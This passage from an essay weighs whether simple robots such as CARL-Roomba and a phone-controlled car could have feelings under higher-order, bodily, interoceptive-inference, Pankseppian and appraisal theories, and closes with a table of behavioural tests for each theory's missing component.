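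The details of nerve insulation probably don't matter this much. Singer and Damasio show that interoceptive nerves differ from others, but not that this difference causes feeling. LeDoux and Brown point out that people whose autonomic nerves have failed mostly report a change in how strong their feelings are. This is better evidence that signals from the body adjust feelings than that they create them.

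The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who co-wrote a 2004 article with Edelman and Krichmar about one of their robots, has a related theory called interoceptive inference. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains it, the brain cannot directly observe the body's internal state, so it has to predict or infer it, just as it uses signals from the eyes and ears to infer what is outside the body.

A simple formula shows what a robot would need:

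new estimate = prediction + k × (sensor reading − prediction)

Here k is the weight the robot gives the sensor reading, from 0 to 1. If it predicts a charge of 0.6, reads 0.4 and has a k of 0.5, its new estimate is 0.5. This is a standard way to combine a prediction with a measurement, and it is much simpler than Seth's theory. The phone-controlled car doesn't estimate its energy, because its program sets the number and always has the exact value. A real battery with an unreliable gauge would be a better starting point than a perfect virtual one.

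Researchers who connect feeling with the body disagree about whether a machine could ever feel. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes a 2026 argument by Fuchs that the feeling of being alive can't be a self-model that neural machinery computes, because the feeling belongs to the life process of the whole organism. If Fuchs is right, adding a battery or gauge to a robot would not make it feel. A computational functionalist, who thinks that the right organisation of information is enough for consciousness, would reply that staying alive is a feature of human consciousness, not of consciousness in general.

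### Feelings without a cortex

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, thought that basic feelings need much less than a concept of oneself. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, he held that mammals share a set of emotional states that arise below the cortex and don't derive from thinking. The systems behind these states, which he named in capitals, include FEAR and SEEKING, which makes an animal explore and forage.

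CARL-Roomba looks more promising by this standard. Its serotonin and dopamine units play roughly the roles of very crude FEAR and SEEKING systems, and its lack of memories or language doesn't count against it. But whether it could feel anything depends on what makes Panksepp's systems produce feelings. It could be what they do, in which case a machine might also have feelings, or it could be something about living tissue.

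His evidence, summarised in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, does not separate the two. Electrical stimulation of certain deep brain regions produces similar emotional responses in every mammal tested, and these responses survive the removal of most of the cortex early in life. The stimulation also works as a reward or punishment, so animals learn to seek or avoid it.

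In all of these animals, the function and the tissue occur together. The argument from one mammal to another also relies on homology: mammals inherited the same structures from a common ancestor, and a robot did not. The evidence is therefore a good reason to attribute feelings to rats as well as people, if one accepts Panksepp's interpretation, but it gives little guidance about machines.

If only the function matters, Panksepp's best evidence for feeling is that animals treat the state itself as good or bad. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* mentions an experiment in which crayfish came to prefer surroundings that they associated with amphetamine. In a robot version, experimenters would raise the level of a modulator whenever the robot was in one corner of the pen, and later check whether it returned to that corner or avoided it.

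CARL-Roomba can't learn about places. Raising its serotonin in a corner would make it withdraw, but once the level dropped, it would treat that corner like any other place. Darwin VII could learn, but its value signal was the same for good and bad tastes. Artificially stimulating that signal would strengthen whichever response was active, so the stimulation would be neither a reward nor a punishment in itself.

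The phone-controlled car would probably pass this test. Its dopamine signal strengthens its attraction to its current location, so raising the signal at an empty location would make the car return there. But almost any program that learns from a prediction error would also pass, so if the test were sufficient for feeling, a few lines of reinforcement learning code would have feelings. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to add a requirement, such as a state that also coordinates a body, or abandon the purely functional version.

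*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* develops a theory similar to Panksepp's and does discuss feeling in terms of a functional mechanism. It credits Damasio with the idea that pleasant feelings register improving chances of survival and unpleasant feelings register worsening ones. The car doesn't meet this condition for felt emotion either, because its virtual energy doesn't affect its survival.

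If basic feelings require living tissue, none of these robots could have them, however many units or connections engineers added. LeDoux and Brown would reject both versions. They don't think the evidence shows that these deep circuits produce conscious feelings even in people, and they suggest that electrical stimulation may cause a vague arousal that people then interpret as fear.

### Events and goals

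According to appraisal theories, an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event, for example whether it helps or threatens a goal and whether they can cope with it, so the same dog may frighten a visitor and delight its owner. LeDoux and Brown regard these theories as higher-order because an evaluation represents information that the brain has already processed.

Krichmar fixed in advance how CARL-Roomba evaluates events. A light excites its simulated serotonin system by the same amount whatever the robot is doing. If someone fitted a solar panel to charge the battery, the robot would still flee from light. Its response to a bump does depend on its current dopamine and serotonin levels, but these reflect recent events rather than any goal.

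The robot's controller has no measure of safety, so it doesn't make the appraisal implied by Chiba and Krichmar's statement that the robot explored "once it sensed the environment was safe". The robot explores when its serotonin has fallen and an object appears. Its serotonin would fall just as quickly if the pen had become more dangerous in a way that its three event detectors couldn't pick up.

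The car comes closer here too. Its dopamine signal grows with its energy shortage, so finding food produces a signal eight times as strong at an energy level of 0.2 as at 0.9. Zou's household robot also evaluates events against a goal, because it treats each "no" from the person as evidence that it has guessed the wrong goal. But the goal belongs to the person, so Man and Damasio's question about whose goals a machine pursues applies to this robot.

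These examples also suggest that appraisal alone doesn't produce feeling. The car's appraisal consists of one subtraction and one multiplication, and a bank's software evaluates a payment against a spending limit in much the same way. Appraisal may explain why someone feels fear rather than anger without explaining why they feel anything at all.

### Tests for the missing parts

A test can show that a robot has the part a theory requires, but not that the theory is right, so a robot that passed might still feel nothing. The tests would still be more informative than watching a robot stay close to the wall, because each requires a result that CARL-Roomba's present controller can't produce.

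For higher-order theory, a useful idea is Edelman's view that a machine could give evidence of some self-awareness, even before it had language, by reporting its state and intentions to another machine. CARL-Roomba could easily transmit its simulated serotonin level, but sending a copy of that number would not be evidence of self-awareness. The report would have to come from the robot's own estimate of its state, and that estimate would have to affect its behavior.

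| Theory | What CARL-Roomba lacks | Test for the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order (LeDoux and Brown) | A representation of itself as being in danger | Make the robot's estimate of its serotonin wrong without changing the serotonin; its report to another robot, and any plans based on the estimate, should follow the error |
| Bodily (Man and Damasio) | A need that it regulates, with real failure as the cost of neglect | Fit a worn battery without telling the controller; the robot should learn to return to the dock sooner |
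| Bodily, with mixing of nerves and body (Singer and Damasio) | Sensors that the body's own chemistry or materials continuously alter | Change the material around a sensor's wiring; the signal should shift by degrees along its whole length |
| Interoceptive inference (Seth) | A prediction of its own internal state | Make the battery gauge jump from 20% to 90% away from the dock; the robot should distrust the reading |
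| Subcortical, if function matters (Panksepp) | A state that is rewarding or punishing in itself | Raise one modulator in one corner; the robot should later seek or avoid that corner |
| Subcortical, if living tissue matters (Panksepp) | Living tissue | No test of behaviour would do; one would have to examine what the robot is made of |
| Appraisal | Goals against which it evaluates events | Let light charge the battery; the robot should stop treating a flash as a threat |
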